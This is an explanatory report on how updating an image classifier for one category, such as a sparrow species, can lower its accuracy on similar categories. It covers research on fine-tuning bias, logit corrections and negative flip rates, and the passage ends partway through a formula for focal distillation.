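# How updating an image classifier on one category can damage its recognition of similar categories

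## What does it mean for an update to damage similar categories?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. Developers continue to update classifiers after release, often because users have found a category that the program gets wrong. A *patch* is any update meant to improve a classifier on one or a few categories, called *target categories*. The *neighbouring categories* of a target are those that the classifier often confuses with it, or whose images produce similar numbers inside the classifier. A patch can damage recognition of these neighbours. For example, a patch for one sparrow species can make the classifier worse at recognising other sparrows, even if its average accuracy stays the same or rises.

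### How a classifier picks a category

A modern classifier has two parts. The first is the feature extractor, a neural network that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the picture into a list of numbers called features. What each feature stands for emerges during training rather than being chosen in advance. In a bird classifier, some combination of features will probably track a streaked breast or a thick bill.

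The other part is much simpler. It holds one list of weights for each category, a weight vector, as long as the list of features. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and the result is the category's raw score, or *logit*. The highest logit decides the prediction. In the notation of Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, the whole rule fits on one line:

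predicted category = the category c with the largest w_c · f(x)

where x is the picture, f(x) its features and w_c the weight vector of category c.

Most classifiers also output probabilities, which they compute from the logits using softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes two properties that matter here. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the category with the highest logit also has the highest probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

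Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a Savannah Sparrow logits of 5.0 for Savannah Sparrow, 4.6 for Song Sparrow and 1.0 for pelican. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 59%, 40% and 1%, so the classifier is right. An update meant to improve recognition of Song Sparrows then raises the Song Sparrow logit on this photograph by 0.5, to 5.1, and leaves the other two unchanged. The classifier now labels the photograph a Song Sparrow, even though its logit for Savannah Sparrow is the same as before. The pelican logit would have had to rise by more than 4 to cause a similar error.

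### Birds as a test case

*Fine-grained recognition* is the task of separating categories that share the same basic parts and differ in small details, such as species of sparrow. It is harder than telling sparrows from pelicans, which current classifiers do easily.

A standard dataset for studying this is CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected the photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to filter out bad ones. They noted that some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers, while photographs of a single species vary enormously in pose, lighting and background. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) reports that each species has 41 to 60 photographs and that many species differ only in plumage detail or bill shape.

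Wah and colleagues' original baseline on this dataset, now outdated, identified the correct species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs, or 17.3% when also given the true positions of the bird's parts. Researchers still use the dataset, but Caltech, which hosts it, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large general collection on which developers first train many networks. Those networks may therefore have been trained on some of the test photographs.

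The larger datasets come from iNaturalist, a website where naturalists post observations with dates and locations, and other users confirm the species. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes a dataset of 5,089 categories of plants, animals and other organisms drawn from the site's archive. Some look very similar, such as two ladybirds, one with two spots and one with seven. The most photographed category had 435 times as many training images as the least photographed, and the best network in the paper reached about 67% accuracy. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (Van Horn, Cole and colleagues, 2021) introduced a successor with 10,000 species and 2.7 million training images. A standard network of the time classified 76.0% of the test images correctly overall, but averaged only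 66.2% across the 1,486 bird species.

### When the pictures change

A *distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the pictures a classifier trained on and the pictures it is given later. The shift is fine-grained when it happens among closely related categories, such as similar bird species, or among varieties within one category, such as varieties of a single species.

The proportions of species can change. A garden camera may photograph many finches in winter and hardly any in June. This is an example of *subpopulation shift*, which *Change is Hard* (2023) defines as a change in how common some subgroups are. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this shift at 546 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They added up the absolute changes in each species'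 share of the images from one period to the next. The sum is 0 if no share changes and 2 if one set of species completely replaces another. Averaged over all periods, one camera scored 0.12 and another 0.77. At the second camera, more than a third of the images shifted, on average, from some species to others between periods.

A species' appearance can also change while its numbers stay the same. *Subset Feature Learning for Fine-Grained Category Classification* (2015) points out this difficulty in Birdsnap, a collection of 500 North American bird species, where males look considerably different from females and young birds from mature ones. At any one camera, vegetation, light and weather change with the season. Moving to another region changes the images and perhaps the list of species too, and *WildIng* (2026) allows for both in its definition of the problem. Each camera also photographs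 the same background repeatedly, and networks learn to use that background as a clue. Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that tests at the training cameras therefore substantially overstate accuracy at new locations. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) starts from this result in its work on British wildlife.

The hardest case to notice is a new subtype of a category that the classifier supposedly knows. The Dark-eyed Junco comes in a grey form and a brown-backed, black-hooded form, and a network trained only on grey juncos may not recognize the hooded ones as juncos. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) tested this problem under controlled conditions in *BREEDS*. They grouped ImageNet's categories into broader ones, trained networks on some members of each group and tested them on the others. For example, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians.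 Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. People's accuracy fell very little on a simplified version with two groups, so the new subtypes were a reasonable test.

Models newer than those 2020 networks train on far more biological data, but their accuracy still varies a great deal from place to place. Without local training, BioCLIP 2, which can classify over 800,000 species, scored above 90% at 161 of Jeon and colleagues' cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

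A developer who tries to improve a classifier's recognition of one species usually creates a distribution shift. Suppose the classifier was trained on 200 species in equal numbers, and the developer collects a few hundred new photographs, all of Song Sparrows. The Song Sparrow's share of the training data rises from 0.5% to 100%, and each of the other 199 species falls from 0.5% to zero. Jeon and colleagues' sum comes to 1.99, close to its maximum. "Song Sparrow" is always the correct answer on the new photographs, so further training rewards the classifier for giving it. If the photographs also come from one region and one spring, the appearance of the images shifts as well as the proportions of species.

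Real retraining sets are seldom that extreme, but milder ones can also do harm. At 20 of their cameras, Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled photographs so far and tested it on the following period. Retraining lowered accuracy, averaged over species and then over cameras, from 75.8% to 53.2%. Narrow data caused only part of this drop, because the scenes also changed over time and there were only a handful of photographs of rare species to learn from. A training method that compensated for rare species and restricted how much of the network could change raised accuracy to 82.2% instead.

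### Four kinds of update

Patches differ in which parts of the classifier they change, and that affects how they can hurt a neighbour.

*Fine-tuning* means further training an already trained model on new, usually narrower, data. In the case Mai and colleagues study, the list of categories stays the same, but the new data cover only some of them. The rest, which the classifier has already learned and can still give as answers, are the *absent categories*.

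In class-incremental learning, an update adds a new category to those the classifier can choose from. The new category needs its own weight vector, which produces a logit that is compared with all the others. Even if none of the old weights change, adding the category can cause errors on images of old categories that were previously classified correctly, and it cannot correct any existing errors on those categories.

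A developer can also calculate new weights directly, without further training. Jeon and colleagues tried one such method, weight interpolation, as a repair after fine-tuning. It replaces every weight with a blend of its old and fine-tuned values, α × old + (1 − α) × fine-tuned, where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 restores the old model. More selective methods change a small part of the network, with the goal of altering its answer on the target and nothing else.

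Full retraining starts from the beginning, perhaps with more photographs of the target category or a different network. Every weight changes, and predictions change across the categories for reasons unrelated to the target. So if a similar category gets worse after full retraining, the patch may not be the cause. Comparing the result with a second retraining that leaves out the patch can show whether it is.

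In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on one set of addition facts and then on another, and found that the second round destroyed much of what the network had learned in the first. They called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it *catastrophic forgetting*. Mai and colleagues count the accuracy lost on absent categories as a form of it. Daga and Ramu use "forgetting" to mean that a network classifies a single training image correctly after one pass through its data and incorrectly after the next, and they warn that the two phenomena share little beyond the name. The name can also mislead by suggesting that the network has lost knowledge, which lower accuracy alone doesn't prove, since in the sparrow example above the classifier scored the Savannah Sparrow exactly as it had before.

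### Why the average barely moves

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a *negative flip* as a test image that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such images among all test images. A *class-level regression* is a fall in accuracy on one category after an update, regardless of how average accuracy changes. "Regression" is meant here in the software engineering sense of something working less well after an update than before.

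The two counts can differ. If the new model misclassifies seven photographs of a species that the old model got right, but correctly classifies three that the old model got wrong, the species has seven negative flips but its score falls by only four. If the new model instead corrects seven, the score stays the same and there is no class-level regression, even though users with the seven newly misclassified photographs now get wrong answers.

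The table describes a classifier for 200 species, tested on 30 photographs of each, 6,000 in all. Its numbers are invented, but the sizes are close to those of CUB-200-2011.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target species (30 images) | 15 | 24 | +30 points |
| First neighbour (30 images) | 26 | 22 | −13.3 points |
| Second neighbour (30 images) | 25 | 21 | −13.3 points |
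| Other 197 species (5,910 images) | 4,734 | 4,734 | 0 |
| All species (6,000 images) | 4,800 | 4,801 | +0.02 points |

The patch has raised accuracy on the target category from 50% to 80%, as intended. But the classifier now gets four photographs wrong in each of two neighbouring categories that it used to get right. Overall accuracy has still risen, by one image in 6,000. A developer who checks only the target and overall accuracy will see that both have improved and release the update.

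Averaging per-species accuracies does not reveal the damage. When every species has the same number of test images, that average equals overall accuracy, so the gain of 30 points still offsets the two losses of 13.3. The damage appears only when each species is checked separately, and each has few test images. In the real test set, according to *Large Neural Networks Learning from Scratch with Very Few Data* (2022), a species has 29 photographs on average, and one has only 11. A single photograph changes the measured accuracy for that species by about 9 points.

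Overall accuracy is even less informative when there are more categories. In a test of 200 equally common species, complete failure on one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The 2021 iNaturalist dataset has about 500,000 test images for 10,000 species, or roughly 50 each. If the network that scored 76.0% on it had completely stopped recognising one typical species, its score would have dropped to 75.99%.

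## What happens when a classifier is retrained on only some of its categories?

Researchers take a classifier that already recognises many categories, fine-tune it on pictures from only some of them, and then test it on all of them. Accuracy rises on the categories included in fine-tuning and usually falls on the others, sometimes to almost zero. Average accuracy across all categories can rise or fall.

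### Camera traps, clip art and fungi

*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers a practical case in which a team installs a camera trap at a new site and wants to adapt its classifier to the local scenery. Only some of the local species appear on camera in the first weeks, so the team fine-tunes on those, and the others turn up later. The original training pictures are unavailable, as is common with a downloaded model.

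They reproduced this with iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 181 animal species at 53 locations. Then they fine-tuned it separately for each of 21 new locations, using only the earliest quarter of that location's training pictures. Averaged over the new locations, accuracy on the species in those pictures rose from 35.7% to 51.1%, while accuracy on the species missing from them fell from 26.4% to 1.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%.

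Even the gain on the fine-tuned species is doubtful. Tu and colleagues also tested both networks on these species after removing the absent ones from the list of possible answers. The original network scored 58.4% and the fine-tuned one 52.7%, with each figure varying by about 2 points between runs. Fine-tuning had apparently not made the network better at telling these species apart, and may have made it slightly worse. Its score rose because it had almost stopped naming any other species. Removing the absent species from the original network's list would have given a higher score than fine-tuning did, without any training.

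The same team ran a more controlled version on Office-Home, a dataset of 65 categories of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They trained a network on one style, fine-tuned it on 30 of the categories in another style, and tested it on all 65 in the new style. Across six pairs of styles, accuracy on the 35 categories absent from fine-tuning fell from 65.7% to 22.4%, and overall accuracy fell from 63.9% to 53.5%. More data made the damage worse. In the move from art to clip art, accuracy on the absent categories was 19.7% after fine-tuning on a tenth of the pictures and 9.1% after the same number of steps on all of them. Tu and colleagues suggest that the larger set moves the weights further from their starting values.

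Their smallest experiment is the most relevant to similar categories. They picked six pairs of fungi from iNaturalist, each with a toxic species and a harmless lookalike. They started from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures and that can recognise a category from its name, and fine-tuned it on 30 pictures of the harmless species. Accuracy on the harmless species rose from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the share of toxic fungi that the network labelled as harmless also rose, from 46.7% to 96.7%.

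This alarming result comes from a very small test of 60 pictures, and the percentages match 14 and then 29 errors on 30 toxic fungi. The test was designed as an extreme case. Labeling a toxic fungus as any of the six harmless species counted as an error, so the figures do not show how often the network chose the look-alike. All twelve categories were fungi from the chosen pairs, so there was no dissimilar category for comparison.

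They also fine-tuned CLIP on one dataset and measured its accuracy on others. In the three cases they show, accuracy tended to fall most on the datasets most similar to the training set, though this result concerns similarity only between whole datasets.

Fine-tuning adapts the network to a new style of picture, but it also biases the network towards the categories in the retraining data. Their remedy tries to separate these two changes. At each step they train ten copies of the network, each on data that leaves out three randomly chosen categories, and average the results. All ten copies adapt to the same style, so averaging preserves that change. Each copy is biased towards a slightly different set of categories, so those biases should partly cancel. They also keep the weight vectors of the last layer fixed, penalise changes in how the network scores the absent categories relative to one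 another, and discourage the features from collapsing into a few dimensions.

On Office-Home, the full package kept accuracy on absent categories at 66.5% and raised overall accuracy to 72.0%. Much of the gain came from holding the last layer fixed. With otherwise ordinary training, that step alone gave 43.4% on absent categories, compared with 22.4% without it. Blending old and new weights after ordinary fine-tuning gave only 25.3%. On the camera traps, a version without the feature safeguard reached 25.2% on absent species and 40.5% overall. The remedy helped CLIP less. Over nine datasets, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on absent categories from 52.3% to 34.8%, and the best version, which also averaged in the old network's predictions, brought it back to 46.0%.

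### Locating the damage

A year later Mai and colleagues, most of whom also wrote the earlier paper, asked which part of the network had failed. They kept Office-Home and eight of the nine CLIP datasets, which come from a benchmark called VTAB. They added ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, and ImageNet-S, which has 50,000 sketches covering 1,000 categories. For these two datasets they took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's photographs, fine-tuned it on a random half of the categories, and tested it on all of them.

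Averaged over the two sets of drawings, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the categories used for fine-tuning and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on those left out. Overall accuracy nearly doubled, from 23.6% to 43.3%, even though the network lost about 85% of its correct answers on the omitted half. The 81.3% is inflated. When the researchers fine-tuned on every category, accuracy on the same half was 72.4%, because the network had to choose between those categories and the rest.

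The researchers first suspected the feature extractor. If fine-tuning had damaged it, pictures from categories left out of the fine-tuning would no longer produce distinctive features. They checked this with a nearest-class-mean test, which averages the features of some held-out, labelled pictures from each category, then assigns each test picture to the category whose average is closest to its own features. The test doesn't use the classifier's weight vectors, so its accuracy depends only on the features.

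The score for absent categories rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the drawings and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. Fine-tuning on half the categories had improved the features for the other half as well. Mai and colleagues attribute this to the features of pictures from absent categories moving along with those of similar pictures used in fine-tuning. There were exceptions, and the two datasets most like a bird guide gave opposite results. The score for absent categories fell from 92.1% to 88.5% on Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, but rose from 77.8% to 88.3% on Pets, which covers breeds of cat and dog.

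With the features mostly cleared, the fault had to lie in how the last layer turned them into logits. Here the researchers split softmax into two factors. For an absent category c,

probability of c = probability of the absent group × probability of c within that group

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a four-species classifier on Song Sparrow and Fox Sparrow, leaving out Savannah Sparrow and Lincoln's Sparrow. For a photograph of a Savannah Sparrow, the classifier then outputs logits of 6 for Song, 4 for Savannah, 3 for Lincoln's and 2 for Fox. Softmax converts these to a probability of 83% for Song Sparrow and a combined 15% for the two absent species. Savannah Sparrow accounts for 73% of that 15%, or about 11% overall. The classifier therefore misidentifies the bird as a Song Sparrow, but it still ranks Savannah Sparrow above Lincoln's Sparrow, the other absent species.

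The researchers found this on a large scale. They tested the network on sketches from the 500 categories absent from fine-tuning. When they allowed only those 500 categories as answers, accuracy rose from 29.6% before fine-tuning to 55.2% after. When they allowed all 1,000, it fell from 23.4% to 5.3%. The network had become better at telling the absent categories apart but had nearly stopped predicting them, because the logits of the fine-tuned categories were too high in comparison.

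During fine-tuning, an absent category is never the right answer, so training only pushes its logit down. In the experiments, the weight vectors of absent categories all moved in nearly the same direction, which mostly preserved the order among those categories. On absent sketches, the logit of the right category and the highest logit among the other absent categories fell by about the same amount. The weight vectors of fine-tuned categories also grew longer, which raises logits, but this explains only part of the bias. A version of the classifier that gave every weight vector the same length scored 3.8% instead of 3.5% on absent drawings, and 29.8% instead of 22.4% on Office-Home.

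Tu and colleagues treated the loss as catastrophic forgetting and designed a training method to prevent it. If Mai and colleagues are right, though, the network still has most of what it needs to recognise the absent categories after ordinary fine-tuning. I find the evidence for the drawings convincing, because the two restricted tests agree and the effects are large, but on Office-Home and the CLIP datasets the features improve by only a few points on average.

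### Adding a constant to the absent logits

If the absent logits are all too low by about the same amount, the obvious repair is to raise them all by that amount. Mai and colleagues borrowed this correction from earlier work on recognising categories without training pictures. It adds a constant, γ, to the logit of every absent category and leaves the others alone:

predicted category = the category c with the largest w_c · f(x) + γ (with γ only if c is absent)

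In the sparrow example, any γ above 2 restores the right answer. With γ = 2.5, Savannah Sparrow scores 6.5 against 6 for Song Sparrow and still has 73% of the absent group's share.

γ is hard to choose without pictures of the absent categories, and the researchers tried two ways to do it. The *average logit gap* method ignores each fine-tuning picture's true category and compares the average logit of the other fine-tuned categories with that of the absent ones. All of these categories are wrong for the picture, so an unbiased network should score both groups about equally, as the original network did on Office-Home. The difference, averaged over the fine-tuning pictures, becomes γ.

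*Pseudo cross-validation* imitates the problem on a smaller scale. The developer divides the fine-tuned categories into two groups, fine-tunes the original network on one and treats the other as absent. Both groups have labelled pictures, so the developer can look for the γ that balances accuracy between them. The researchers repeated this with three divisions and then applied the chosen γ to the real fine-tuned network.

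The table shows percentage accuracy on fine-tuned categories, absent categories and all categories, in that order. The researchers chose the "best possible" constant by looking at the test answers, so its accuracy is an upper limit for the method.

| | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | VTAB (eight datasets) | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23.5 / 23.8 / 23.6 | 59.3 / 57.4 / 58.3 | 61.8 / 65.5 / 63.8 |
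| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 / 3.5 / 43.3 | 86.4 / 39.1 / 62.8 | 88.3 / 22.4 / 53.5 |
| Leave-out averaging with safeguards | 62.1 / 23.1 / 47.5 | 83.9 / 43.5 / 63.8 | 78.2 / 66.6 / 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, γ from average logit gap | 80.3 / 30.5 / 55.9 | 85.3 / 48.2 / 66.8 | 87.7 / 44.9 / 65.0 |
| Fine-tuning, γ from pseudo cross-validation | 60.1 / 54.0 / 57.1 | 47.1 / 67.8 / 57.4 | 82.3 / 63.1 / 72.2 |
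| Fine-tuning, best possible γ | 73.6 / 47.6 / 60.8 | 75.6 / 62.8 / 69.3 | 79.1 / 66.9 / 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning on all categories | 72.4 / 69.8 / 71.1 | 79.8 / 81.3 / 80.6 | 81.2 / 82.9 / 82.1 |

Adding a single number after training recovers a great deal of accuracy. On the drawings, using the average logit gap raises accuracy on absent categories from 3.5% to 30.5%, which is higher than before fine-tuning, and lowers accuracy on the fine-tuned categories by one percentage point. On Office-Home, pseudo cross-validation does about as well as the much more elaborate leave-out averaging.

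Neither way of choosing γ is reliable. The average logit gap tends to correct too little. It raises overall accuracy on all three benchmarks, but on Office-Home it leaves accuracy on absent categories about 20 points below the original network's. Pseudo cross-validation recovers more of the accuracy on absent categories but sometimes overcorrects. On VTAB it lowers accuracy on the fine-tuned categories to 47.1%, which leaves overall accuracy below the original network's. Even with the best possible γ, accuracy is about 10 points lower than after fine-tuning on every category.

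The two papers also differ on whether to fix the last layer during retraining. Tu and colleagues found that fixing it was crucial, while Mai and colleagues found that it made the features worse. On Office-Home, the nearest-class-mean score for absent categories was 73.7% before fine-tuning, and it fell to 69.5% with the layer fixed but rose to 75.8% with the layer free to change. Mai and colleagues guess that training will suppress the absent categories either way, and that it distorts the features if it can't change the last layer. The two findings can both hold, because fixing the layer helps when the developer applies no correction afterwards but hurts when they do.

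### One constant and one confused pair

A developer who patches a classifier for Song Sparrow cares about a few particular confusions, and a constant that works on average may not fix them. In the four-species classifier, the photograph of the Savannah Sparrow is classified correctly only if γ is above 2. Suppose a photograph of a Song Sparrow scores 5.5 for Song and 4 for Savannah. The classifier labels it correctly without the constant, but any γ above 1.5 would change the label to Savannah Sparrow. No single constant gets both photographs right, so the developer can only choose which species the classifier gets wrong.

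A third photograph shows a Lincoln's Sparrow. The classifier gives it a logit of 3.8 for Lincoln's and 4.1 for Savannah. Both species are absent from the fine-tuning data, so the correction adds γ to both logits and Savannah still leads by 0.3. If fine-tuning reversed the order of two similar species that are both absent, this correction cannot restore the original order.

Categories unlike the target make γ even harder to choose. A photograph of a pelican may score far higher as a pelican than as any sparrow, and so need no correction. If γ is based on an average over 199 absent species, most of them unlike the target, it may be far too small for the two or three that resemble the target. Using a separate constant for each similar species would avoid this, but choosing those constants requires labelled pictures of the species, and a developer who has such pictures could include them in the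 fine-tuning instead.

Neither method of choosing γ works with only one target category. The average logit gap requires fine-tuned categories other than the true one, and pseudo cross-validation requires at least two categories to divide. Because only differences between logits matter, adding γ to every other logit is the same as subtracting γ from the target's, so the correction amounts to weakening the patch's effect.

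The published experiments don't come close to testing an update on one category, such as a sparrow, that leaves out similar ones. Mai and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on a random half of the categories, so each category's neighbours were split by chance between the fine-tuned and absent groups. They report accuracy for the whole absent group but not for near neighbours separately. On the sketches, they also tried groups of related categories, such as all 118 categories of dog, and found smaller improvements than with random groups. But fine-tuning on all the dogs includes the categories most similar to each dog and leaves out unrelated ones such as trucks and televisions, which is the reverse of the sparrow update. Improvements also shrank when they fine-tuned on fewer categories, especially on Office-Home.

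The training algorithm also matters. The researchers compared six optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum worked well over a wide range of settings. Adam and similar methods, which adjust the step size for each weight, did noticeably worse with badly chosen settings and matched SGD only when the learning rate was small enough.

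### Networks that lose less

The size of the loss varies widely, and some networks lose very little. Mai and colleagues repeated the drawing experiments with a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50. On the sketches, its accuracy on absent categories fell only from 21.9% to 19.3%, while ResNet-50's fell from 23.4% to 5.3%. On ImageNet-R, the transformer's accuracy halved from 24.4% to 12.2%, still a much smaller loss than ResNet-50's drop from 24.2% to 1.7%.

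The network's design is not the whole explanation, because the CLIP network in the VTAB tests was also a vision transformer, and its results varied widely between datasets. Its accuracy on absent categories fell from 70.4% to 69.1% on Caltech101, a set of varied objects, but from 20.3% to 1.2% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of land use. EuroSAT's categories may be harder to separate, but it also had six times as many training pictures for a tenth as many categories, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the larger drop.

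The more recent *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (Gandhi and Gandhi, 2025) claims that the problem can be absent. It used YOLOv8n, a small detector that draws boxes around objects and names them, and that already covered the 80 everyday categories of the COCO dataset. Gandhi and Gandhi fine-tuned the detector on six kinds of fruit at three depths, from only the final layers to more than half the network. Deeper training raised the fruit score from 0.675 to 0.773 on a scale from 0 to 1. The COCO score was 0.367 at every depth.

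The paper does report little forgetting, but its test differs from the experiments above, where the damage came from old and new answers competing for the highest logit. The combined detector had separate output layers for the old and new categories, so their answers never competed. The COCO score counted only predictions of COCO categories, so it would not have dropped if the new layer had called an apple a plum. I am also a little wary of a score that agrees to three decimals after such different amounts of retraining. The paper describes the old detector as the "unmodified parts of the network" in one place, but elsewhere says it relies on features that fine-tuning may have changed.

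Evidence on the larger pretrained models is less direct. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several of them on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011, including CLIP and DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. They then used an automatic method to attach a word, such as "green" or "elephant", to individual units in each network. Fine-tuning generally reduced the number of different words and shifted them towards the new task. That suggests the features narrowed, which seems at odds with the improvement that Mai and colleagues measured. But a network can lose its unit for "violin" without becoming worse at recognising sparrows, and the researchers trained on every bird species and did not test accuracy on absent categories.

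## How many correct predictions does an ordinary update break?

Any retraining changes some predictions, so if a classifier gets worse at recognising a species similar to the one a patch targeted, the developer has to work out how much of the loss would have happened with any retraining.

Chance flips cannot explain the largest losses, such as the fall in accuracy from 23.8% to 3.5% on the categories that Mai and colleagues left out of fine-tuning, because they run in both directions and nearly cancel over hundreds of categories. They may not cancel for a single species with 30 test photographs, so they could explain a fall in accuracy there.

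### Counting flips

In symbols, the negative flip rate (NFR) is

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old prediction right and new prediction wrong]

The sum runs over all N test images, and the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is a mistake by the old model that the new model corrects. The change in error rate equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate.

The NFR has a ceiling that depends on accuracy, since a model that gets 5% of images right can lose at most 5%. To compare updates at different accuracies, Yan and colleagues divide by the rate one would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated:

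relative NFR = NFR / [(1 − old error) × new error]

Two networks with the ResNet-18 design, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, were trained separately on ImageNet and had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the second network broke about 3,220 of the first network's correct predictions and repaired about 3,195 of its mistakes, a net increase of 25 errors. The negative flip rate (NFR), the share of all images whose predictions went from right to wrong, was 6.44%. If the two networks' mistakes had been unrelated, the NFR would have been 0.6976 × 0.3029, or 21.13%, so the relative NFR is 6.44 / 21.13 = 30.5%.

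### The same recipe twice

Larger networks behave similarly. Two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues assume an even split between positive and negative flips, which gives a negative flip rate (NFR) of 5.2%.

Those networks started from random weights. Most developers start from a pretrained network, which doesn't remove the problem. When the team fine-tuned the same ImageNet network twice on iNaturalist, the NFR was 7.77% and the relative NFR 31.9%.

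Daga and Ramu's data also provide a usable figure for CUB-200-2011, although they collected the data for another purpose. They compared several ways of drawing training pictures, two of which amounted to the same uniform random draw on this dataset, so the paired runs of DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, differed only by chance. Across three pairs, between 219 and 389 of the 5,794 test photographs were classified correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other, counting each direction separately. The average is 5.3%. At the networks' accuracy of about 77%, that is a relative NFR of roughly 30%, close to the values for ImageNet and iNaturalist.

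At that rate, a species with 30 test photographs loses 1.6 correct predictions on average and gains about as many. If flips were independent and equally likely for every species, about five of the 200 species would still have a net loss of four or more by chance. Each neighbour in the invented patch at the start of this report lost four. A developer who scans 200 species for drops of that size will find some after any retraining. These drops are convincing evidence against the patch only if they occur in neighbours the developer picked beforehand, or recur when the developer repeats the retraining. Real flips are probably less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, so results for the hardest species will vary more.

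It is also hard to predict which photographs will flip. Yan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty for each test image from how much the predictions of a group of networks differed. Images that flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many that didn't flip.

### When the update changes something

Most updates change something on purpose. The table gives percentages for four ImageNet updates from the same 2020 experiments, with relative rates calculated using the formula above. For the last two rows, the paper reports relative rates of 19.5% and 41.9%, but the 19.5% does not match the paper's own error rates.

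| Update | Old error | New error | NFR | Relative NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed (ResNet-18 twice) | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 30.5 |
| Larger network (ResNet-18 to ResNet-50) | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 27.1 |
| Twice as many pictures per category | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 23.6 |
| 500 categories become 1,000 | 19.30 | 23.65 | 8.05 | 42.2 |

The larger network is clearly better, but it still breaks one correct prediction for about every two mistakes it fixes. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 3%, meaning that AlexNet classified about 3% of the test images correctly and ResNet-152 got them wrong.

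Adding categories breaks the most correct predictions. Yan and colleagues trained the old network on 500 random ImageNet categories and the new one on all 1,000, then tested both on the original 500. Some extra error is unavoidable because the new network has twice as many answers to choose from. The exact rise in error is a little doubtful, since the paper lists the new network's error as 23.65% on both the original 500 categories and all 1,000. But a later team repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and found an NFR of 9.15%, so the direction is not in doubt.

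Starting the new network from the old one's weights, which might keep the two close and so reduce flips, lowered the NFR from 3.98% to 3.28% in the experiment with added pictures. With added categories it made almost no difference (7.96% against 8.05%). In both experiments, the new network's overall error was more than a percentage point higher than after training from scratch.

Developers often update a classifier repeatedly, labelling more pictures and retraining it each time. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which pictures people label next. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, retrained a network after each round of labelling. Accuracy rose steadily on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny pictures in 10 and 100 categories. The negative flip rate (NFR) between rounds fell on CIFAR-10 but rose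 on CIFAR-100.

They then varied the number of categories within CIFAR-100. The NFR fell over the rounds with 5 or 20 categories and rose with 50 or 100. It also rose when they unbalanced a 15-category version by cutting the training pictures of seven categories from 500 to 100 each and the test pictures of the other eight from 100 to 10 each. They suggest that categories with few pictures have unstable boundaries, which each new batch can shift. But because they report the plain NFR rather than the relative one, part of the rise may occur because a network that starts out poor has few correct predictions to lose. Whatever the cause, a ten-category benchmark doesn't provide a suitable baseline for a bird classifier with hundreds of unevenly photographed species.

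The proposed remedy, RoSE, restricts labelling to pictures whose predicted category changed since the previous round and whose new prediction looks wrong. On CINIC-10, a larger ten-category dataset, a common selection rule reached 63.5% accuracy with a negative flip rate (NFR) of 10.1% after about 20,600 labels. With RoSE, accuracy was 64.6% and the NFR was 8.9%. RoSE was less reliable on the 200 categories of TinyImageNet, where it lowered the NFR in fewer than half the rounds for three of seven selection rules.

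Researchers have since applied the same count beyond ordinary accuracy. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* that an update can make a classifier vulnerable to deliberately altered images that the old version resisted. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the NFR to models that learn to decline unanswerable questions.

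### Training the new model to agree with the old

In *distillation*, a developer trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Used in an update, it would preserve the old model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Yan and colleagues' *focal distillation* puts more weight on the images that the old model classified correctly:

loss = ordinary training loss + Σ [α + β × 1(old model right)] × D(new, old)

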